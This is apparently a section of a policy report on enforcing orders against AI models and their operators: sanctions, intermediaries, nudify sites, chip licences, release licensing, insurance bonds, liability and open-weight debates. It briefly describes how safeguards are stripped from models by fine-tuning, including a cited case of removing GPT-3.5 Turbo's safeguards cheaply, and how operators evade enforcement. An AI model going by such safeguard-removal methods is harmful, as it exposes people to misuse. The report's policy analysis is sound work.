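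Suppose two blocked founders own 30 and 25 per cent of a new AI company. Together they hold 55 per cent, so an American cloud provider may not serve the company from the day it opens. If that company owns half of another, the second company is blocked as well. Blocking companies by ownership is much faster than proving successor liability, because nobody has to compare staff, customers or model weights.

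But the rule depends on ownership, not control. If the founders cut their combined stake to 49 per cent and a friend holds the rest, it no longer applies, even if they still make every decision. The Treasury would then have to block the new company by name. EU and British sanctions also cover companies that sanctioned people control, which closes this gap but makes it harder for a bank or cloud provider to judge whether a company is covered.

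Under US export controls, the Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. For a long time, a listed company could often avoid this requirement by buying through a subsidiary that the list did not name. On 29 September 2025 the department extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed parties. It suspended this Affiliates Rule on 10 November, after a trade truce with China. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026 unless the department extended it, so exporters need to check whether the rule is in force.

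Ownership rules would usefully supplement a stop order against people like Alder's founders, who may open one company after another. They would not cover strangers who download published weights, since nobody on the list owns any part of their businesses. The rules also work only if the target needs something from the country that imposes them, and someone running a small model on a home computer abroad may need neither an American bank nor an American cloud provider.

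### What a national order still achieves

A Greek official told Solomon that the authority never expected to collect its €20 million fine and had imposed the maximum to "name and shame" Clearview. Unpaid penalties can also make it more expensive for the company to enter the European market later, and a buyer with European assets would have to consider whether it might end up paying them. They also make later violations look worse. According to the Library of Congress' *Netherlands* (2024), the Dutch authority took Clearview's decision to carry on after other countries' sanctions as a sign of intent.

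The people in Clearview's photos have gained much less. A Greek woman is safer from a search by the Greek police, but an American officer can still upload her picture and find her. An order against an AI system abroad would have similarly uneven effects. A national ban on a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice protects residents who would otherwise have used it. But if the system helps people break into computers, anyone abroad can still use it against residents.

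## Can hosts, app stores and computing providers be made to enforce an order?

A regulator who cannot reach an operator may still be able to reach the companies the operator relies on. Even an anonymous website needs a domain name, a server, a way to take money and a way for customers to find it. It often gets at least one of these from a large American or European company.

The closest AI example of operators that keep reappearing comes from "nudify" services, which use AI to undress people in photographs. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) counted 181 such websites, with over 40 million visitors a month, and found that a smaller number of connected groups often run them. Bellingcat's *Behind a Secretive Global Network of Non-Consensual Deepfake Pornography* (2024) linked four brands, Clothoff, Nudify, Undress and DrawNudes, to what looked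 like one operator, partly because many of their web addresses shared dedicated servers.

A regulator would have to find out who runs each AI nudifier site before suing it. The sites' suppliers are fewer and easier to identify. Indicator's *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* found that 62 of the 85 sites in a 2025 sample apparently used Amazon or Cloudflare to host or deliver their pages. Customers could sign in to 53 of the sites through Google. Orders to these three companies would therefore have affected most of the sample.

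### What intermediaries must do now

Few laws require hosts, app stores or computing providers to help stop an AI system. Perez found that none of the forty instruments in his survey addresses the sites that distribute models. The closest is China's rule, in force since July 2026, that app stores must remove offending companion apps, but it does not cover the model behind an app.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a host that learns it is storing illegal content must remove it quickly or risk liability. The largest platforms must also assess and reduce the risks their services create. The AI Act adds powers from an older EU regulation on product safety. If nothing else would eliminate a serious risk, a national authority can order a website's operator to remove content about a product and, if the operator refuses, require internet companies to restrict access to the site. In the United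 States, section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects hosts from most civil claims over what users upload. An American repository can therefore usually refuse a regulator's request to remove a user's upload, unless a specific law or court order backs the request.

| Intermediary | Main duties now | What it can detect | Where users can go instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model repository | EU: remove illegal content it knows about. US: mainly copyright notices | Exact copies and derivatives that name their parent | Other repositories, torrents |
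| Cloud or inference provider | Sanctions and court orders; in the EU, also illegal content it knows about | The customer and the chips used; sometimes the model | Foreign or smaller providers, their own machines |
| App store | EU: reduce risks. China: delist some apps | The app's description and behaviour | Websites, chat bots |
| Search engine | EU: reduce risks and remove some personal results | Web addresses and page text | Bookmarks, links, social media |
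| Payment company | Rules on financial crime and sanctions | The merchant and its transactions, unless disguised | Cryptocurrency, go-betweens |
| Domain registrar | Court orders | The web address and the registered owner, who may be fictitious | A new address |
| Chip maker | Export licences | Who bought the chip | Smuggled, older or consumer chips |

Cloud companies differ in how much they know about what runs on their servers. A company that sells access to a model runs the model itself, so it can comply within hours if an order names that model. A company that rents out bare servers knows who is paying and how heavily the chips are being used. To learn which model is running, it would have to look inside the customer's machine, which its contracts may forbid and encryption may prevent.

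Search engines help people find nudify tools. An earlier study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found them through simple searches on Google and Bing, according to 404 Media's *New Research Shows Deepfake Harassment Tools Spread on Social Media*. But in the institute's 2026 data, only 25 per cent of visits to the ten busiest sites came from unpaid search results, while 52 per cent came directly, so removing the results would mostly reduce the number of new customers. Search results can currently remain after a site is gone, and *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) recommends that search engines automatically remove every result for a domain once the authorities have seized it.

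These businesses exist to make money, as Patane stresses in *(Don't) Look at This Photograph*, so payments are a natural target. Pressure from payment companies contributed to Civitai's ban on models of real people. But many nudify sites display familiar card logos and then route the payment through a cryptocurrency go-between. Some also take Telegram Stars, a currency that Telegram chat app users can buy through Apple's and Google's stores. Apple and Google may therefore be processing money for services they would not allow in those stores.

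### Would a 48-hour removal rule work for models?

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, a US statute of May 2025, offers a template for a duty on hosts. If an intimate image of someone is published without their consent, they can ask the platform to remove it without going to court. As Perez explains, the platform must remove the image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The FTC enforces this duty, which has applied since May 2026. Britain has also adopted a 48-hour limit, but the EU has no fixed deadline, according to Shultz and colleagues.

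The removal duty covers images but not the tools that make them. In the two weeks after the Act passed, Indicator's *AI nudifiers pivot to video* found ten nudify services still using mainstream platforms such as Apple, Google and Meta.

A similar rule for models, limited to identical copies, would be easy to apply because a repository can find those copies by their hashes, but it would miss altered versions. If a repository held the banned model, 20 exact copies and 80 altered versions, the rule would remove 21 of the 101 files.

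Altered images are easier to detect than altered models, because software can recognise a picture that someone has cropped or resized. The closest equivalents for models are the tests that compare weights or answers, which are slower and may flag an unrelated model. A repository also can't tell from a model's weights whether it is dangerous, and 48 hours is too short to test it properly. The request should therefore come from an authority that has already tested the model. Otherwise a company could have a competitor's model removed just by complaining. A sensible rule might allow 48 hours for exact copies and two weeks for suspected derivatives, with a chance for the uploader to respond.

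Developers themselves have no easy legal way to control copies of their models. Meta used a copyright notice against copies of LLaMA, but Chae and colleagues point out that copyright requires a human author, so model weights may not qualify for it. A usage policy on a developer's website may also be hard to enforce, because American courts are often sceptical of terms that people can find only by following a link.

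### Nudify services and the EU ban

In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 nudify sites, which had received more than 200 million visits in six months. By June 2025 ten of the sites were offline or inaccessible from California, and one operator, Briver, had agreed to pay $100,000 and stop. That is a good result for one city, but many other sites were still running.

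In June 2025, Meta sued Joy Timeline HK, the Hong Kong company behind the nudify app CrushAI, to stop it advertising on Facebook and Instagram. That autumn Meta still ran at least 9,156 advertisements for 11 nudify tools, according to Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year*. Meta can refuse advertisements without suing anyone, so better screening would probably have achieved more than the lawsuit.

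App stores have produced one of the clearer successes. In March 2026, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue easily found nudify apps in Apple's and Google's stores. By June, the same search terms no longer brought them up. Apps with more discreet descriptions may have remained in the stores, and the services' websites were unaffected.

The AI Act has banned AI "nudification" services in the EU since 2 December 2026. Nobody may market or use them there, and fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. The ban also covers general image generators that lack adequate safeguards (Koever, 2026, *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*). Someone who strips the safeguards from an open model is responsible for the altered system.

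Nine of the ten most-visited nudify sites still opened in Germany and Italy on the first morning of the EU's ban on AI nudifiers, according to *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026). *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reports that the one site that appeared to be down was governed by Estonian law.

Mantzarlis also tested ten sites with an AI-generated picture of a person who does not exist. None rejected the picture because of its content, and six returned a nude image for free. The sites' main precaution seems to be asking users to confirm that they have consent. The test gives little reason to think the sites would stop someone who lied about having consent, though it does not prove that they broke the law, because an invented person cannot refuse consent.

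It is too early to call the ban a failure, but some governments were not ready for it. Austria had not named an authority to enforce it, according to the country's Green party (Grüne, 2026). The European Commission has used the Digital Services Act to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they keep nudify apps from spreading, but the requests do not require any removals.

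No traffic figures are available yet for the period since the ban. Ten leading sites had over 10 million visits in October 2025, 4 per cent more than six months earlier, according to Indicator. The ten most-visited sites had more than 38 million in October 2026. This nearly fourfold rise may partly reflect differences in which sites were counted, but nothing suggests that the earlier lawsuits and removals shrank the business. Only about a sixth of the October 2026 visits came from the EU, so even a perfect block there would not affect most of the traffic.

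At least two of the sites sent photos to a model they labelled Qwen, the name of Alibaba's open-weight model family. If the sites run their own copies, Alibaba cannot switch those copies off. Alibaba also has a weak legal position, because most Qwen models have permissive licences, and Chae and colleagues found that neither the licences nor the models' information pages mention Alibaba's usage policy.

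### How long does disruption last?

Copyright holders have been trying website blocking for longer than anyone in AI. British courts made internet providers block The Pirate Bay in 2012. Brett Danaher and colleagues found that its users moved to other pirate sites or disguised their location, and did not increase their use of legal services. When the providers blocked 53 pirate sites in 2014, affected users pirated less and used legal subscription services 7 to 12 per cent more. Blocking many sites at once seems to work much better than blocking only the most famous one. This may not hold for AI tools that make fake nude pictures of classmates, because their users, unlike film pirates, have no legal alternative.

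In 2022, Cloudflare and other companies stopped serving Kiwi Farms, a harassment forum, and the site suffered outages for several weeks. Then the campaign against it lost momentum and the users came back, according to Anh Vu and colleagues at Cambridge University.

Vu and colleagues also studied "booters", websites that customers pay to knock other sites offline. After police seized a large group of them in December 2022, more than half returned under new addresses, typically within a day. The returning sites had 80 to 90 per cent fewer visitors, but attacks worldwide fell by only 20 to 40 per cent, and the drop lasted about six weeks at most.

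Botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, can take longer to rebuild. Police seized the servers behind Emotet, one of the largest, in January 2021, and it reappeared that November. Such operations also need many companies to cooperate. The group that contained the Conficker worm, which spread from 2008, was voluntary. Perez notes that one participant recalled that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

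A nudify operator is more like a booter (a DDoS-for-hire service) than a botnet, because it keeps its model and code when it loses its web address. A regulator should therefore expect seizing the address to disrupt the service for only weeks. That may be long enough in an emergency, for example while software companies repair the flaws that a banned model can exploit.

### How much memory does a model need?

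A computer must hold a model's weights in memory to run the model at a useful speed. The memory needed is roughly the number of parameters multiplied by the number of bytes used to store each one. The table compares a small model with DeepSeek's R1.

| Model | Storage per parameter | Memory for the weights | Hardware that can hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 2 bytes | 16 GB | A gaming computer with a large graphics card |
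| The same, compressed | Half a byte | 4 GB | An ordinary laptop |
| R1, 671 billion parameters | 1 byte | 671 GB | A server with eight 141 GB chips |
| R1, compressed | Half a byte | About 336 GB | A desktop with 512 GB of memory |

A server with eight 80 GB chips, a common size in data centres, has 640 GB of memory, slightly too little for uncompressed R1. If larger chips rent for $3 an hour each, running R1 on eight of them all month costs about $17,500. An operator who rents them from a cloud company has an account that the company can close.

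Compression weakens this control. In 2025 enthusiasts ran a compressed R1 on a single Apple desktop that cost about $10,000. This setup is too slow to serve thousands of customers but fast enough for one person. Orders to cloud companies therefore work best against a business that sells access to a very large model, and poorly against a single well-equipped attacker.

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites research that found public cloud centres with AI chips in only 30 countries, and estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's computing power in large AI clusters. An order to American cloud companies would therefore cover much of the capacity an operator might rent, but not capacity in China.

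### Customer checks and chip licences

Banks must check who their customers are, and some researchers want cloud companies to do the same. Proposals that Ansari reviews would have cloud companies identify customers who develop advanced AI, keep records and help enforce the rules. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a narrower rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify foreign customers' identities and report foreigners who trained certain powerful models. The department had not finalized the rule by mid-2025.

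Cloud companies already collect payment details and check customers against sanctions lists, but they do not generally check whether a customer is running a banned model. Ansari observes that checks suit training better than everyday use, because a company that trains a large model rents many chips for a long time, while everyday use consists of huge numbers of small, automated requests. An identity check also would not reveal which model a customer runs. Erin, the stranger who serves Alder's banned model from published weights, could give her real name, pass the check and load Quill an hour later.

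Some researchers propose building the control into the chip. As Perez describes it, an AI chip would contain a security module and would work only while it had a valid licence key, which the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically. The regulator could stop a machine by declining to renew the key, without knowing where the machine was. No AI law in his survey requires such chips. US export controls restrict who can obtain advanced chips, but not what the owner runs on them.

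Chip licences would take years to have much effect, because chips already in use lack the required module. Smuggling is also a problem. American prosecutors broke up a network that had moved at least $160 million of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, according to Gomes. Refusing a licence would also stop everything else running on the chip, including other customers' work if several shared it. Anyone who stole the signing keys might be able to disable large numbers of computers or keep a banned operator running.

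### Objections

Critics of these duties fear private censorship. In 2014, the EU's Court of Justice required search engines to remove certain results about people, and it left the companies to weigh privacy against the public's interest in information. A host that can be fined for leaving a model up, but not for taking it down, will remove too much. The danger is smaller if a public authority makes the decision, publishes its reasons and leaves the company only to carry it out. Some danger remains because officials can also pressure companies informally, without issuing an order that anyone could challenge.

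Even a justified order can harm bystanders. In 2025, Spanish internet providers acting under court orders obtained by the football league LaLiga blocked Cloudflare addresses used by pirate streams. This also cut off many unrelated websites that shared those addresses. Perez proposes that emergency orders to infrastructure companies should identify the activity to stop, limit disruption to other users, and expire after a short period unless the agency shows they are still necessary. Those affected should also get a prompt review. Under these rules, an order could name a file or a customer account, but blocking an address that thousands of sites share would rarely be justified.

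A repository can compare public files with a list of banned hashes without reading anyone's messages, but a cloud company that wanted to recognise an altered model on a rented server would have to inspect private files or the model's answers. Ansari notes that monitoring individual requests to a model intrudes on users' privacy much more than monitoring a training run. Most banned models do not justify such an intrusion, so regulators should accept that some altered copies will go unnoticed on private servers. A warrant to inspect one suspected customer would be easier to defend.

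The objection with the most evidence behind it is that restrictions displace users. Gomes argues that if governments restrict open models without offering an alternative, users will move to informal channels and foreign providers, where nobody can audit them. Subsidised access to monitored cloud services could keep more legitimate users on those services, but it would not attract people who want to avoid monitoring. How much displacement matters depends on the danger. An order that deters most casual users of a nudify service prevents a great deal of abuse, but an order against a model that can help someone attack a power grid has to stop the most determined users too.

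## Would conditions set before release work better than orders afterwards?

A developer usually holds the only copies of a model until it publishes them. Before publication, a regulator knows where to find the developer and could refuse to allow the release it wants. After publication, the regulator has to deal with everyone who downloaded the file. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan describes open release as irreversibly giving the world all of a model's capabilities, including any that malicious fine-tuning might bring out. The main argument for acting before release is that a regulator can end a mistaken delay a few months later but cannot undo a mistaken release.

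### Do safeguards survive modification?

Developers cannot yet build safeguards into a model's weights that nobody can remove. If they could, publishing the weights would matter much less. Tse and colleagues report that existing safeguards typically fail when a user modifies the model, for example by fine-tuning, merging or compressing it. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the best methods of making a model forget dangerous knowledge withstand only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning, which is a short training run. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) urges developers of open models to invest in sturdier safeguards, but describes the most promising ones as early-stage.

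A developer can still find out before release what its model could do without safeguards. Testers fine-tune the model for misuse and measure the result, which requires full access to the weights. Tse and colleagues consider this test necessary before any open release, but it is rare. Casper and colleagues know of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer reported such a test before release.

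A model that passes a pre-release test may still turn out to be dangerous. Ramakrishnan points out that people may discover the best ways to draw out a model's abilities only after its release, so the test measures only what the model can do with the methods known at the time.

### Licensing and staged release

Under a licensing system, a developer would need permission before publishing the weights of a powerful model. Independent testers would try to misuse the model and compare it with models already available. The regulator would then approve the release, refuse it or attach conditions.

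In one version, developers pay private organisations licensed by the government to test their systems before release. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, objects that letting developers choose their own auditors creates a conflict of interest. He would require liability insurance instead, because an insurer that misjudges the risk loses its own money.

Staged release is less drastic than refusal. A developer might first offer a hosted model to companies that run critical infrastructure, then open it to the public, and publish the weights last. Anthropic went through the first two stages with Mythos and Fable. The hosted stages reveal problems while the developer can still switch the model off, and give software companies time to repair flaws the model can find.

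The developer can also give trusted researchers the weights while everyone else uses the hosted version. This helps research, but each recipient adds to the risk that the weights will leak, as Meta's LLaMA weights did.

A licence binds only developers that the regulator can reach, and does not affect models already in circulation. Williams and colleagues expect rules on original developers to be necessary, but warn that these rules may push developers into restricting harmless modifications.

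### Registration and past sanctions

Hadfield's proposed register would let a government suspend a model and require commercial buyers to stop using it. A register could also store the evidence investigators need to recognise copies, such as each model's hash, its parent model and its replies to secret prompts. Each entry should identify the people who control the developer, preferably by a permanent number like those Australia gives company directors.

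No published proposal for AI appears to require applicants to disclose past sanctions, but a licensing law could easily add this. Applicants would have to list every order or penalty against the company, its owners and managers, and any business those people had run in the past five years. Suppose Alder's founders apply for a licence under a new company name after the order to withdraw Quill. If they disclose the order, the regulator can apply its terms to the new company from the first day. If they hide it, the regulator can revoke the licence because of the false answer, which is much easier to prove than continuity between two businesses.

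The founders could put a relative's name on the form, so it should also require the names of those who provide the money and make the decisions. It should not cover ordinary employees, since an engineer who once worked for Alder has done nothing wrong. A company that never applies for a licence will not fill in the form.

### A firm that cannot pay

Fines and damages deter a company only up to the value of what it owns. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it could not pay for the harm it might cause.

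Suppose a firm with $5 million in assets plans to publish a model that has a 1 per cent chance of causing $500 million of harm. The expected harm is $5 million, but the firm's own expected loss is only $50,000, because it cannot lose more than it has. A safety measure costing $1 million would halve the risk and cut the expected harm by $2.5 million, which is more than it costs. But it would cut the firm's expected loss by only $30,000, to 0.5 per cent of its remaining $4 million, so a firm interested only in money would not pay for it.

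With a bond, the regulator would refuse permission until an insurer or a group of investors had guaranteed a fixed sum for victims. The table is based on the assumption that these guarantors charge the firm exactly what they expect to pay out, and charge less if it adopts the safety measure.

| Compulsory cover | Price without the measure | Price with the measure | Does the measure pay for itself? | Money for victims |
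|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 | No | At most $5 million |
| $100 million | $1 million | $500,000 | No | At least $100 million |
| $500 million | $5 million | $2.5 million | Yes | $500 million |

The benefits of requiring a bond start to cover its costs when the bond reaches roughly $200 million. A smaller bond would compensate some victims but wouldn't make the model any safer.

Full cover would also stop some releases. With the measure, the firm would spend $3.5 million of its $5 million before earning anything. Stopping a release is a good result if the release would do more harm than good. But a developer that gives its model away receives little of the benefit, so it may be unable to afford cover for a release that would be good for society.

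### Cover that outlives the company

The money must also be out of the company's reach. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, which a regulator could make a condition of a licence. Investors put their money into a separate legal entity, and the developer pays them a regular fee. If a defined catastrophe occurs, the investors lose their money. Because the developer never owns this money, the founders cannot move it to a new company, and the developer's other creditors cannot claim it.

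The cover must last as long as the model can cause harm. Ordinary insurance lapses when a company stops paying for it, but a published model can cause harm years after its developer has closed. The regulator would therefore have to demand several years of cover, paid for in advance. Even then, the cover would pay for the damage but would not remove any copies.

Compulsory insurance can be an effective barrier. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how nearly all major oil ports require tankers to be insured. When tankers carrying Iranian oil could not get cover, they could not unload, and Iran's exports plummeted. Nobody checks insurance papers when someone downloads a model, so the developer's cover has to be checked before the model is published. Insurers are also retreating from AI, and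 if none will sell the cover, requiring it amounts to a ban on publication.

### Liability for releasing a model

Weil and Arnold (2025) argue in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that insurance is unlikely to work without liability. A company has little reason to insure against damages that no court would make it pay.

Under American negligence law, someone injured by a model must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the developer would have to pay however careful it had been. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares advanced AI with blasting, which already carries strict liability because it is dangerous even when people do it carefully. The Future of Life Institute (2026) has offered state legislatures a bill based on the same idea.

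Ramakrishnan prefers negligence, partly because of the judgment-proof problem. In one of his examples, a developer with $5 billion in assets has a model that could do $200 billion of damage. It can choose among three safety programmes:

- A basic programme costs $10 million and leaves a 1 per cent risk.
- An advanced programme costs $50 million and leaves a 0.5 per cent risk.
- A comprehensive programme costs $200 million and leaves a 0.1 per cent risk.

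Moving from the basic programme to the advanced one costs $40 million. Under strict liability, this reduces the developer's expected loss by only about $25 million. Under negligence, a court might find that the advanced programme was reasonable care, in which case the developer would owe nothing. That would save it about $50 million, so the advanced programme would be worth buying.

The argument does not extend to the comprehensive programme, which would reduce the expected harm by $1.8 billion. It costs $190 million more than the basic one, and escaping liability completely is still worth only $50 million to the developer. Neither kind of liability therefore gives the developer enough reason to choose the programme, but a licence could require it.

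Liability can also discourage testing, because a developer that investigates its model's dangers may produce evidence that plaintiffs can use against it. Ramakrishnan thought in 2024 that compulsory safety rules might be premature, but he now thinks they are urgently needed because highly dangerous capabilities have begun to emerge.

Open release also leaves a gap in product liability, the special rules for defective products. Those rules cover commercial sale and distribution, so Ramakrishnan thinks they almost certainly do not apply to a developer that publishes weights without a commercial motive. Negligence law would still apply. According to Gomes, the EU's revised Product Liability Directive similarly exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Extending product liability to non-commercial releases might also cover a hobbyist who puts the model into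 a free app, because the rules apply to everyone in the chain of distribution.

### The case for open weights

Supporters of open weights argue that openness makes AI safer. Independent researchers need the weights to study how a model works inside, and a hosted service does not provide them. If developers stopped publishing weights, outsiders would have to rely much more on what companies chose to tell them.

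The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) says that open models increase competition and are especially useful to non-profits such as the Institute. Google could obtain a licence that required $500 million of cover far more easily than a university could.

Open models can also help defenders. A hospital's security staff can use one to find flaws in the hospital's software before an attacker does, without sending patients' records to another company. Ramakrishnan, who otherwise favours rules before release, thinks it may often be good for society to publish a model with strong hacking abilities once many similar models exist.

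Restrictions in one country may achieve little if developers elsewhere publish comparable models. The Singapore Consensus says open models trail the best closed ones by only several months. In April 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicted that Chinese open models would match Mythos's abilities within a year and a half.

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes worries particularly about poorer countries, most of which cannot train their own models. Without open weights, they would have to send their data to foreign companies and depend on those companies for access. He compares weights to encryption software, which the US government tried and failed to keep from spreading abroad in the 1990s.

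Gomes also argues that the real weakness is fine-tuning, which restricting weights does not address. Researchers removed the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted model, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service with ten training examples, for less than $0.20.

Ramakrishnan's article contains a strong answer to this, though it was not written as a reply to Gomes. A company that offers fine-tuning on its own servers can watch for abuse and cut off the customer, but it has no control over weights it has published. The $0.20 experiment shows that hosted models need better monitoring, but not that publishing the weights adds no risk.

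Some of Gomes's evidence that restrictions drive users to less visible channels is also indirect. He cites the smuggling of AI chips and a survey in which 69 per cent of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited AI tools. These examples show people getting round restrictions, but they don't measure what happens when a developer never publishes a model. In that case, people have no copies to pass around, although they can choose another model. Gomes accepts that licensing and access limits can reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities.

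### Does the First Amendment protect weights?

An American licensing law would also face a challenge under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict speech. Critics argue that weights resemble computer code, which courts have sometimes treated as speech, and that a model's answers are speech too. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that this objection is quite weak.

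The argument about code began with Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student who wanted to publish an encryption program in the 1990s. The State Department refused permission under its export rules. A federal appeals court ruled for Bernstein because cryptographers use source code, the form that programmers write and read, to explain ideas to one another. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government settled before the rehearing, but other courts have followed the opinion's reasoning.

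In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, Rozenshtein (2024) accepts that the First Amendment can protect the research and source code behind a model. He argues that it does not generally protect the weights, because even an expert cannot read billions of numbers and the weights' main purpose is to instruct a machine. Digital rights groups and academics disagree, and told the US government in 2024 that restricting publication could unconstitutionally hinder scientific discussion.

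Researchers do learn from examining weights. Rozenshtein responds with the law professor Orin Kerr's comparison to a new padlock. Handing over the padlock may be the best way to explain it, but that does not make padlocks speech. The comparison is convincing for ordinary downloads. Rozenshtein allows exceptions, such as when a restriction stops people from using a model at all or when someone publishes weights as a political protest.

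It is also unclear whether the First Amendment protects a model's answers. Lyons (2026) argues in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* that it protects many of them. The first court to face the question said it was "not prepared" to hold that they are speech, and the case then settled.

A licensing law might be upheld even if courts treat model weights as speech. In 2001 the Second Circuit treated a program for unlocking DVDs as speech but upheld an injunction against distributing it, because the restriction targeted what the program did. But courts are more suspicious of laws that require permission before someone speaks. They usually require such laws to provide clear criteria, prompt decisions and access to a judge, which a fair licensing system should have anyway.

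### The added risk, the substitutes and the cost of error

Much of the disagreement is about how much danger a particular release would add. Tse and colleagues describe research that fine-tunes open models for biological or cyber misuse and compares them with models people can already use. Both sides could accept such a test in principle but may disagree about which models to include in the comparison.

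The value of a refusal also depends on how soon a substitute appears. Suppose a model would enable ten extra cyberattacks a month, and a foreign developer will publish an equally capable one in six months. Refusing the release would prevent about 60 attacks. If an equally capable model is already available to download, the refusal would prevent almost none, and researchers and small companies would still lose the use of the new model.

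The two sides also disagree about who should bear the harm from a regulator's mistakes. Refusing a harmless model hurts its developer and would-be users, while approving a dangerous one may hurt people who have never used AI. Compulsory insurance would shift much of the financial cost of that second mistake to the developer, but it would also favour large companies.

The case for requiring a licence is therefore strongest when a model would be the first openly available one with a severely dangerous capability, and weak when it adds little to what people can already download. A refusal should lapse when an equally capable model becomes available elsewhere, unless the regulator can show that withholding one more would still prevent harm.
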